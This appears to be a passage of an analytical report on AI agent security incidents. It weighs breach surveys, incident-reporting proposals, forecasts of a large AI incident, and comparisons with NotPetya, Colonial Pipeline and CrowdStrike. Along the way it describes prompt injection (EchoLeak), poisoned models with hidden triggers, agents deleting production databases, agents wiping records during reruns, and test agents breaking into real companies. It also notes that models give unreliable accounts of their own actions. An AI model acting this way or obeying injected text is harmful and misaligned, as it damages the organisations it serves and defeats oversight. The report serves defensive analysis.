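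Some entries in the monitor do not describe an event. One, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Because the monitor can include survey results like this one, a forecaster who cites both the survey and the monitor may be counting the same evidence twice.

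As with the ROGUE-AI incidents, a rising total may only reflect wider use or more press attention. Aviation has long had this problem. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot show the total number of incidents or a stable trend.

### What IBM's breach study measures

Researchers can calculate a proportion from a survey because they ask a known number of organisations the same question. However, the result applies only to organisations like those in the sample.

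More than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which announced the company's latest Cost of a Data Breach report. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The Ponemon Institute conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it.

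All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21% is therefore a share of breached organisations, and the share among all organisations, including those not breached, must be lower. The "one in four" in the headline refers instead to attackers' use of AI, mostly for impersonation and malware.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that breaches of AI systems disrupted operations at 31% of the organisations that had one. IBM's announcement does not include this figure. Of the 600 organisations sampled, 13% had such a breach, so the 31% represents about 24 organisations. The disruption they reported could have been anything from a delay in processing orders to a stopped production line.

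Incidents involving AI tools that employees used without approval were more common. Baker Donelson puts their share at 43% in 2026, up from 20% in 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird writes that these incidents frequently disrupted operations but gives no number. In the 2025 report, 39% of them disrupted operations.

The rise from 13% to 21% is weak evidence of a trend. IBM recruits different organisations each year, and its 2025 report says the sampling was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply. Another 8% of organisations in 2025 did not know whether their breach had involved an AI system. Some of the increase could come from organisations getting better at recognising such breaches.

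The study also leaves out the events that forecasters worry about most. IBM excludes very large breaches from its calculations, and its 2026 sample includes none with more than 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Incidents without a data breach do not qualify either, so a study like this would miss the San Francisco stoppage.

Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. However, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. Since about 60% of the whole sample lacked them, a high figure among the breached organisations was likely anyway. The difference between 60% and 92% still suggests that such controls help, but it is much weaker evidence than the 92% figure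 appears to be on its own.

### "Confirmed or suspected"

Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, reported a much higher figure in an announcement on CIO Dive. It said 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the previous 12 months. According to Shadow AI Watch, the sample was 919 people in leadership and technical roles, plus a separate poll of 750 technology executives.

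Suppose a clerk at the kitchenware shop sees that the refund agent has emailed a customer's order details to an unfamiliar address. The clerk reports a possible leak, then discovers that the customer has two email addresses. The shop could truthfully answer yes to a survey question asking whether it had experienced or suspected an incident. If 88 of 100 firms answer yes to such a question, anywhere from none to 88 of them could have had a confirmed incident.

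The wording covers privacy mistakes as well as attacks, and "agent-related" doesn't require that the agent was at fault or that anyone was harmed. Summaries of the result can also leave out that incidents may only have been suspected. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), for example, states that over 80% of firms in all major industries "are reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

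The survey's respondents cannot be typical of businesses in general. Of those surveyed, 88% reported trouble with an AI agent, but only a quarter of American establishments use AI at all, according to the Census Bureau's latest figures.

Other surveys give very different results. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey for the company Token Security, with 418 responses. The Cloud Security Alliance ran another for the security company Zenity. *99% of Organizations Got Hit by a SaaS or AI Security Incident* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports a survey of 500 American security chiefs by the security company Vorlon. NeuralTrust, another security company, published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026).

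| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Confirmed or suspected security or privacy incident related to an agent | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Incident related to an agent | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Vorlon | Security incident involving agents | about 33% |
| NeuralTrust | Breach related to an agent | 20% |

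The shares reporting an incident fall as the wording gets narrower, but the samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Vorlon's survey gives the clearest comparison because both of its figures come from the same security chiefs. Its headline figure of 99% covers any incident involving AI or software rented over the internet, which includes most of the software a modern office uses. Only about a third reported an incident involving AI agents.

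### Why the records are incomplete

A company has little to gain from announcing that its AI assistant has leaked a file. Fear of exposing trade secrets can also discourage reporting, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents involving agents.

Other victims may not know that an agent was involved. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. This makes surveys about agent incidents less reliable too, since many respondents would have trouble identifying such an incident.

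Ordinary logs often lack the evidence needed to explain why an AI agent acted. The payment company's log might record that someone used the kitchenware shop's key to refund £40 for order 48213, but not the email that led the agent to do it. The prompt containing that email may have existed only while the agent was working. If the shop kept the whole prompt, investigators could find the suspicious instruction, but they would still have to infer whether the model acted because of it. The model's own explanation is unreliable, as the Replit case showed.

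The evidence may also be gone before anyone looks for it. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations took an average of 181 days, or about six months, to identify a breach. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who plants instructions gradually could outlast the minimum retention period.

There is also no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents. Existing proposals cover attacks on AI systems in general and agent failures that don't involve an attacker. Without a shared format, two companies can describe the same kind of attack so differently that nobody connects the two reports.

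Unreported attacks do not account for the whole gap, however. The number of serious attacks on agents may really be small so far. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research supporting Proofpoint's view that attackers have little reason yet to give up familiar methods such as phishing.

### What an incident report would contain

Two of the proposal's authors drew up a list of information to collect, using contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. Applied to a wrongly refunded kettle, its main items would look like this:

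| Information | In the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning text | The customer's email and everything the model wrote before requesting the refund |
| Origin of outside data | The invoice or web page the agent fetched, and which version |
| Data read and written | A saved note telling the agent to trust this customer |
| Autonomy, as designed and as exercised | Whether a clerk was supposed to approve the refund, and whether one did |
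| Tools available and tools used | The agent's power to issue refunds, and the exact amount and order number it sent |
| Identity and delegation | Whose access rights the agent used, and which person or program gave it the task |
| Other agents involved | Any messages exchanged with, say, a fraud-checking agent |

Several items on the list cover both what the design allowed and what happened. When the agent issues a refund without a clerk's approval, the shop has a broken control to repair if its rules required that approval, and needs a new control if they didn't.

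Keeping all these records is expensive and creates new risks. They would contain customers' personal details, and the full list includes the authentication tokens the agent used. Stored working tokens would attract the same kind of thief as LiteLLM's gateway, so the shop would do better to record which key the agent used without copying the key. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe how an attacker could cause an incident at a rival company in order to read the confidential information in the resulting report. They therefore distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from the smaller amount it discloses. They have not settled which items should be mandatory, and they call the scheme preliminary.

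Aviation shows that reporting can be mandatory without making people afraid to report. European aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details from reports and protect those who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI.

### The duty to report

Since 2 August 2026, Article 73 of the EU AI Act has required providers of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used to manage critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed the other main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest. For now, a provider may have to report an incident even though the Act does not yet require it to keep the logs that would explain what happened.

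The duty is also limited to actual harm of the kinds the law lists, so a break-in alone does not trigger it. A flaw like EchoLeak falls outside it unless someone uses the flaw to cause such harm. The kitchenware shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Under separate rules, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Data protection law also applies when an attack exposes personal information, whether or not AI was involved.

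Better reporting would reveal more incidents, but it would not show how many agents ran without one. Road safety statisticians can compare crashes with distance driven. A similar measure for agents might be harmful actions per million tool calls. Calculating it would require AI providers and their larger customers to publish how many calls their agents make.

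## Forecasts of a large incident and how they have fared

Forecasters cannot estimate the chance of a large incident from incident records, so they have relied on judgement. They disagree about what will happen and when, and some of their forecasts could come true without an attacker.

### Gartner: infrastructure shut down by mistake

On 12 February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction concerns AI in *cyber-physical systems*, which include operational technology, robots and drones.

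Gartner analyst Wam Voster said the next great infrastructure failure might come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner gave the example of a power network that uses AI to balance generation and consumption. A misconfigured model could misclassify ordinary demand as instability and cut off power to whole regions. Voster added that even developers cannot always predict how a small change in settings will affect a complex model.

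A shutdown could plausibly happen this way, but Gartner's announcement gives no probability and no data on how often such mistakes occur. Gartner also has an interest in attracting attention, since it sells research and uses the announcement to advertise a client report and six security conferences.

Gartner does not say how much infrastructure must stop, or for how long, for its forecast to come true, and "by 2028" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. The forecast is much more likely to come true if a brief failure of one power company in any G20 country counts than if it requires a shutdown across much of a country and an investigation tracing it to the AI's settings.

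No publicly known event has passed the strict test. The American flight stoppage of November 2026 halted national infrastructure in a G20 country, and Forrester's *Cybersecurity Trends* attributes it to a change at two locations that reportedly destabilised communications at 17 of 22 control centres. That resembles Voster's scenario of a well-intentioned engineer, but nobody has reported that misconfigured AI was responsible. Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan did involve AI, but its cause is unpublished, and a taxi service in one city is unlikely to count as national infrastructure.

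### Forrester: a breach and dismissals

Forrester, another research firm, published its security predictions for 2026 at the start of October 2025. The first prediction in *Predictions 2026* is that a deployment of AI agents will "cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". The deadline is therefore 31 December 2026.

Forrester reasoned that generative AI had already caused several data breaches since 2022 and that agents would make them more common. It argued that agents without safeguards may sacrifice accuracy for speed. It recommended its own security framework, AEGIS, and offered guidance sessions, so it stands to gain if readers take the warning seriously. The Infosecurity Magazine article *Forrester* interprets the prediction to cover both accidental and deliberate breaches.

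The prediction requires a single event in which an agent deployed by an organisation causes a public breach and people are dismissed as a result. The closest match happened at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The agent's advice was wrong, and following it exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as "Sev 1", a serious incident, according to OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Meta said the data did not leak outside the company, according to Knowles (2026) in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*.

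In the clearest case of a dismissal, an unnamed Indian startup fired a developer whose AI-generated code had broken its live system, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026). But this was a system failure, with no reported breach.

| Event in 2026 | Did an organisation deploy the agent? | Was there a public breach? | Did anyone lose their job over it? |
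|---|---|---|---|
| Indian startup's failure | Unclear, since the code may have come from a simpler tool | No | Yes |
| Meta's data exposure | Yes | Undecidable | Not that anyone has reported |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | No, the data was lost but not exposed | Not that anyone has reported |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, the agents came from a laboratory test | Yes | Not that anyone has reported |

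As of 5 December 2026, the first element of Forrester's forecast is met, because Meta's staff were using an agent in their work. It cannot be determined whether the Meta incident counts as the predicted public breach. The incident is public knowledge, and many definitions of a data breach include access by unauthorised employees, but Forrester may have meant data reaching outsiders. The public record does not show the predicted dismissals, though a company can dismiss someone without announcing why.

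AI models also broke into other real companies during security exercises. *The AI Law Professor* (Martin, 2026) describes a model that took several hundred rows of customer data from a company it had mistaken for a fictional target, and nobody noticed for three months. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent under test caused the breach, so the case fits the prediction only if "deployment" includes tests.

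Forrester's prediction of a breach was fairly safe. In NeuralTrust's survey, 20% of respondents reported a breach related to an agent, and even if most were mistaken, at least one such breach was likely. Forrester also predicted dismissals, which made the prediction much more specific, and no incident has matched that part. Forrester considers such dismissals unfair because it attributes these breaches to a series of failures, not to one employee.

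Forrester's *Predictions 2026* (2026) advertised a mid-year review of its security predictions for 17 July, open to clients or to anyone who paid $300. Forrester published its next set of predictions in September. One is that a bug in AI-generated code will cause a global outage across several industries in 2027, because companies are writing and patching software with AI faster than they can test it (Gibson, 2026, *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend*).

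That prediction doesn't require an attacker either, and the failing software doesn't have to contain AI. A worldwide outage would be easy to recognise, but its cause would be harder to establish. After Microsoft's outage in November 2026, outsiders had to rely on the company's statement that AI had not caused it.

### Experian: agents sent against agents

Experian, a credit-reporting company, published its thirteenth annual data breach forecast on 2 December 2025 (Bruemmer, 2025, *Experian Forecast*). Unlike Gartner and Forrester, Experian predicted an attack on the AI itself.

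Experian wrote in its *2026 Data Breach Industry Forecast* that hackers "could" insert their own AI agents into a victim's network of agents and disrupt how the victim coordinates or controls that network. The hackers might then interfere with operations, steal money or goods, or hold the network to ransom. At the kitchenware shop, for example, a fake fraud-checking agent could tell the refund agent that every claim was genuine.

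Experian also predicts that AI agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches". Its predictions cover 2026 "and beyond", so this one has no firm deadline.

Experian's evidence does not support either claim very well. It cites an IBM finding that attackers used AI in 16% of breaches, mostly for phishing and impersonation. Those attacks use AI to deceive people, so the finding provides little evidence about attacks on a victim's agents. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations had a breach of an AI system, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls. Experian misreports the 97% as the share of all participants that had an AI-related security incident.

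Experian attributes 68% to 95% of breaches today to human error. If each breach had only one cause, agents could account for at most 32%, and overtaking human error would require a large change. In practice the causes overlap, so when an employee gives an agent too much access and the agent leaks a file, an analyst could blame either.

Experian sells breach-response services, including notifying customers and running call centres, and says it helped respond to more than 3,000 breaches in 2025. It calls the forecast an attempt to look into its "crystal ball" and warns readers not to rely on it as formal advice.

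The first claim would come true if an intruder's agents disrupted a real organisation's agents. No publicly documented incident clearly qualifies. The October attack on LiteLLM came close, because the attacker entered a system that ran the company's coding agents, but nobody has reported that the attacker sent in agents of their own. At Hugging Face, the intruders were agents, but their targets were mostly ordinary servers.

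### A wave like SQL injection

David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published on 8 December 2025, gives a more cautious warning based on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites were protected. After a decade of breaches, safer tools became standard, and the attack is now rare on websites.

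David C fears that prompt injection could follow the same course when organisations add generative AI to most of their applications. If developers don't design those applications with prompt injection in mind, he writes, "a similar wave of breaches may follow". He gives no date, number or probability.

His centre is a government body with no product to sell, so his warning deserves more weight than a vendor's. The centre still has some incentive to warn too often, because people are more likely to blame a security agency for a missed attack than for a false alarm.

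A sustained rise in breaches traced to prompt injection would support the warning. A year or two without such a rise is only weak evidence against it, because SQL injection took more than a decade to peak. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so a similar delay would put its peak in the 2030s, though it could come sooner because AI is spreading quickly. If the rise never comes, either the warning was wrong or developers heeded it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

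The comparison may also be too optimistic about how such a wave would end, since prompt injection may never have a fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection.

### Luck mistaken for safety

The security researcher Johann Rehberger expects trouble for a different reason. He borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation ignores a safety rule so often without harm that ignoring it becomes normal. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals after earlier shuttle flights, but managers came to accept it because those flights had returned safely.

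Rehberger applies this to companies that let AI act on text from outsiders. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or stop checking. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

If each session with a coding agent has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster, about 90% of programmers will have had no trouble after 100 sessions, and many will conclude that their precautions are unnecessary. Yet a group of 1,000 programmers would have had about 100 disasters over those sessions. Programmers who were careful at first may also start giving their agents more access, so each disaster would do more damage than it would have at the start.

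In January 2026, Willison (2026) used this argument in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* to predict a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He admits that he too runs such agents with almost unlimited access, and that each time nothing bad happens to his computer he thinks "oh, it's fine". He thinks the worst version would be a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to every software package its victims can publish.

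The year's best-known incidents don't match Willison's forecast, which has about a month left. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials, and the agents at Hugging Face exploited flaws in ordinary software. By his own account, Willison predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and has been wrong each time.

Rehberger's argument explains why organisations might be badly prepared for an attack, but it cannot be used to predict when one will come. It also assumes that organisations learn nothing from smaller failures, but Replit separated its databases after a single customer complained. In the same episode as his disaster forecast, Willison predicted that in 2026 programmers would solve "sandboxing", which means running code where it cannot damage the rest of a computer. If they did, the disaster he expects would be less likely.

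These forecasts are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had reached the same view separately. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions about his article, and Willison's forecast draws on Rehberger's essay.

### Probabilities and insurance

None of these forecasters gives a probability, which makes it hard to tell a good forecast from a lucky one. They use "will", which sounds certain, or "may", which is compatible with almost any outcome. If Gartner had given its prediction a 20% chance, one missed deadline would prove little, but readers could check whether about a fifth of its 20% forecasts came true.

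Forecasting platforms ask people for probabilities on questions with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Gartner's forecast would need more detail to become such a question. The question might ask whether, before 1 January 2029, an official investigation will find that misconfigured AI cut off electricity to at least a million people in a G20 country for an hour. The probability would depend heavily on those details, and changing the hour to a day could probably halve it.

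Insurers have a stronger reason than most to estimate the risk accurately, because they lose money if they price it too low. For now, though, forecasts about insurance come largely from the security industry. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) reports that security experts expect gaps in cyber insurance as agents spread. Executives at Cribl, which sells software for managing security data, predict a cyber insurance "reckoning", according to The Datatech Times' *Cribl executives issue five cybersecurity predictions for 2027* (2026). An AI tool drafted that article from Cribl's own announcement, and an editor checked it.

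An insurer might exclude AI incidents from a policy even if it thinks they are unlikely, because many customers could claim at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 shops for £100,000 each, and each shop has a 1% chance of losing its AI agent to an attack in any year. The insurer would pay about £1 million a year on average. If the attacks are independent, about ten shops will claim in a typical year. But if all the shops depend on the same AI provider, they might all claim together once in a century, and the insurer would owe £100 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the single large payout could bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay £1 million every year.

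The insurer may not be able to tell which arrangement it has. Forrester's *security risk management* warns that AI providers that look separate may rely on the same testing firm, infrastructure or source of data. An exclusion may therefore reflect uncertainty about shared suppliers more than an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

### What three quiet years allow

A record with no large incidents still contains some information. Suppose a forecaster counts only attacks on an AI system that stop a large organisation's main work for at least a day, and finds none in three years. If such attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, then:

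`chance of no attack in 3 years = e^(−3r)`

Here *e* is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely three quiet years become. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the forecaster rejects any rate that would produce so quiet a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

`r = ln(20) ÷ 3 = about 1 attack a year`

At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next two years is:

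`1 − e^(−2 × 1) = about 86%`

Much lower rates also fit the record.

| Average attacks a year | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in the next two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 86% | 10% |
| 0.2 (one in 5 years) | 55% | 33% |
| 0.5 (one in 2 years) | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 5% | 86% |

The absence of attacks so far is consistent with a chance of an attack in the next two years anywhere from almost zero to about 86%. This does not mean that all values in that range are equally likely, or that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below one. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as how often attacks succeed in tests and how many criminals are trying.

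Even this wide range assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely while the use of AI is changing so quickly. If the number of agents instead doubles every year and the risk per agent stays constant, the expected number of attacks also doubles every year. Counting the first year as one unit of use, the past three years total 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and the next two total 8 + 16 = 24. The same 95% test then gives an upper limit of about 0.43 attacks per unit, or about ten attacks in the next two years. The upper limit on the chance of at least one attack rises from 86% to almost 100%.

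The risk per agent could also change, since better safeguards would lower it and giving agents more access would raise the damage from each attack. Criminals copy methods that work, so one success could lead to several more within weeks. No such attack is on record, but one may already have stopped a company that did not disclose it.

### The case for doubting the forecasts, and a reply

Many of these forecasts are arguably worded so that they are almost certain to come true. In its list of threats for 2026, Forrester expected enterprises to experience "one or more" of five, including "concerns over agent threats". A single concerned company would be enough to fulfil that forecast, even if no incident occurred. Forrester also predicted that an AI agent acting alone would prevent at least one major outage in 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand, but it is hard to confirm that an outage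 would have happened without the agent. The firm has also made more precise predictions, such as that spending on quantum security would exceed 5% of security budgets.

Many of the forecasters also sell protection against the risks they predict. *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (Pogorelec, 2026) includes predictions about the risks of agents from SailPoint, which sells access-control software. Forrester seems uneasy about alarmist coverage of AI. On 30 September 2026, the day it predicted AI failures and global outages for 2027, it also published an article telling business leaders not to let "AI doomsday headlines" dictate their strategy.

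Forecasters also rarely judge their own predictions strictly. Experian had predicted that more teenagers would take up hacking in 2025, and as support it cites the number of American teenagers who had experienced cyberbullying, which doesn't measure how many took up hacking. To defend its prediction that internal fraud would rise, it cites a survey in which 61% of American companies had suffered insider breaches in two years, but a single figure cannot show a rise.

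Incident records can include forecasts. The OECD's incident monitor lists Experian's forecast under the title *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), although the OECD notes that the forecast reports no specific incident caused by AI.

These are good reasons to ignore the dates and the confident wording, but the danger could still be real. Aim Security sells security products, but the EchoLeak flaw it found was real, and Microsoft had to fix it. Some warnings also come from people who don't sell security products.

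Willison's failed predictions also leave open a substantial chance of a large attack in the coming year. If the chance of one in any six months were 20%, four such periods in a row would pass without an attack about 41% of the time. At 70%, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so the same record would count heavily against someone who had predicted 70% each time. Willison gave no number, so his record shows only that "soon" was wrong.

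An organisation also has to choose its precautions before anyone can settle the argument. A backup that the kitchenware shop's agent cannot delete will be useful after an accident like the one at PocketOS, even if Gartner, Forrester and Experian all turn out to be wrong. Paying for 20 standby clerks is harder to justify, because their value depends much more on how often the shop expects to lose its agent and for how long.

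## How these threats differ from earlier cyber incidents

Large cyber incidents happened before organisations gave any work to AI agents. NotPetya in 2017, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021 and a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 each stopped more work than any of the six AI cases, so they are a baseline for judging what AI changes.

### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence, which wanted to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure. American prosecutors later charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

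The NotPetya attack began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to send tax information to the government. According to Lawfare, the hackers redirected computers checking for M.E.Doc updates to their own server in France, which sent back malicious files. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread from computer to computer by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it collected administrators' passwords from each infected computer's memory. It could therefore use passwords from one unpatched computer to enter patched ones.

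The screens showed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no system for tracking the codes that would unlock the files. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Some of its terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, and business took two weeks to return to normal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania group of hospitals and clinics, lost its most important medical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

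The eight listed companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported total costs of about $1.8 billion. The economists estimate that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, with losses concentrated among customers that had few other suppliers. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) cites an estimate of $10 billion for the whole attack.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

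Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 AM on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office systems. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted the company's business computers. Colonial's own staff, rather than the attackers, then shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline in about 15 minutes.

Colonial Pipeline's chief executive explained in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) why the company had shut down its pipeline. Nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and staff feared that it would reach the computers controlling the pipeline. Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, after days of fuel shortages and panic buying.

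The attackers entered Colonial Pipeline's systems on 29 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*. Blount, the CEO, said they probably used an old remote-access profile that the company had not meant to leave active. Tucker and Fox (2021) reported in *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* that Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and the Justice Department recovered most of it. The ransom does not include the losses that the shortages caused for others.

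### CrowdStrike, 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident, not an attack. CrowdStrike makes a security program that watches Windows computers for intruders, and it regularly sends the program new settings that describe suspicious behaviour. At 04:09 UTC that day, it sent out a faulty settings file. A bug in the software that checks such files let this one through, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). When the security program read the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area and crashed Windows.

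CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of Windows machines. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows machines running the program were online again by 29 July.

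Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it benefits if companies take the figure seriously.

### Eight features compared

In the table, "stronger form" means that AI makes an older problem harder to deal with.

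| Feature | Earlier incidents | AI-enabled systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone patch the flaw? | Yes. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw before NotPetya | Microsoft closed EchoLeak's route, but prompt injection has no reliable fix | New for software |
| Does the attack need malicious code? | NotPetya and the Colonial attackers used it | An email in plain English was enough for EchoLeak | Stronger form |
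| Whose authority does the damage? | NotPetya used stolen administrators' passwords | At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found | Stronger form |
| Can investigators reproduce the behaviour? | CrowdStrike traced the crash to one file | Agents wiped the records in about half of the Replit rebuild's sessions | Stronger form |
| How do people notice corruption? | Colonial's employee found a ransom note | A poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears | Stronger form |
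| How do organisations recover? | Maersk reinstalled its computers | Replit restored a snapshot, but a poisoned model may need retraining | Unchanged, except for poisoned models |
| How far does one failure spread? | CrowdStrike's file reached 8.5 million devices | Users downloaded the tampered LiteLLM releases of March about 119,000 times | Unchanged |
| Can outsiders tell attack from accident? | CrowdStrike published the cause within five days | The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is still unknown | Stronger form |

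### Patches and plain text

Each of the earlier incidents had a technical remedy. Colonial closed the old remote-access profile, and CrowdStrike began adding a check for the kind of file that had caused the crash. Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of breaking other software, but a firm had a real defence against NotPetya if it installed the Windows update on every computer and kept the malware from stealing a password. Prompt injection is different because an agent might still follow a stranger's instructions even if the firm installs every update on the day it appears.

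This problem is new for software, but organisations have always had it with their staff. A convincing email might fool an accountant into believing it came from the boss, and no software patch can prevent that.

Text-only attacks also existed before AI systems. SQL injection is one example, but its text has to form part of a valid command, whereas the EchoLeak email read like a normal message to an employee. An attacker therefore needs less technical knowledge, and security programs that look for malicious code have less to detect. CrowdStrike's faulty file was also data rather than code, but it caused damage through an ordinary bug that programmers could find and correct.

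Several of the AI cases still needed conventional code. The people who attacked LiteLLM wrote malware, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited two software flaws. The first two rows of the table therefore describe prompt injection much better than they describe attacks on AI-enabled systems in general.

### Using somebody else's authority

A company can change stolen passwords and watch for signs of theft, such as a login from a new country at three in the morning. Those signs are missing when an attacker steers an AI agent, because the agent uses its own credential from its usual server.

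For decades, attackers have tricked programs into misusing their own privileges, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The Teams service in EchoLeak was a confused deputy, but it only fetched a web address for the attacker. An attacker's text could cause a language model with 20 tools to misuse any of them, in any order, so the problem becomes more serious as an agent gets more tools.

### Repeating a failure, and noticing one

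CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to a particular file and a particular mistake in reading it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that nobody can trace the output of today's AI models to specific training data or parameter values, even though companies are letting these models take important actions.

The randomness in a model's answers also means that one clean rerun proves little. If an agent deletes the wrong table in one session out of ten, the chance of seeing the deletion at least once in *n* reruns is:

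`1 − 0.9^n`

An investigator needs 22 reruns for a 90% chance of seeing the fault, and the provider may have replaced the model since the incident. Ordinary programs can also have intermittent faults, for example when two tasks finish in an unlucky order, which is why this problem is listed in the table as a stronger form of an old one. But programmers who find such a fault in an ordinary program can usually identify the lines of code responsible.

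The cyber agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn in joint guidance that AI agents can act faster than people can review their actions, and that the range of tools available to them makes a particular action harder to explain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The damage at Maersk was obvious because staff computers stopped working. Many AI failures are equally obvious, such as a deleted database or a taxi blocking a fire engine. False refunds are harder to notice because the shop's database keeps working and the entries look like all the others. Dishonest bookkeepers have hidden fraud this way for centuries, but with AI, staff may also dismiss the false entries as the model's ordinary mistakes.

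### Recovery

Most recovery work has not changed. Operators still need a surviving backup to restore a deleted database and a new key to replace a stolen one. Even the San Francisco stoppage, like the CrowdStrike outage, required people to go to some of the machines in person.

Colonial Pipeline's staff scanned the company's systems for malware before restarting the pipeline. No scan gives the same assurance that an AI model hasn't been poisoned, although this problem has so far come up only in experiments.

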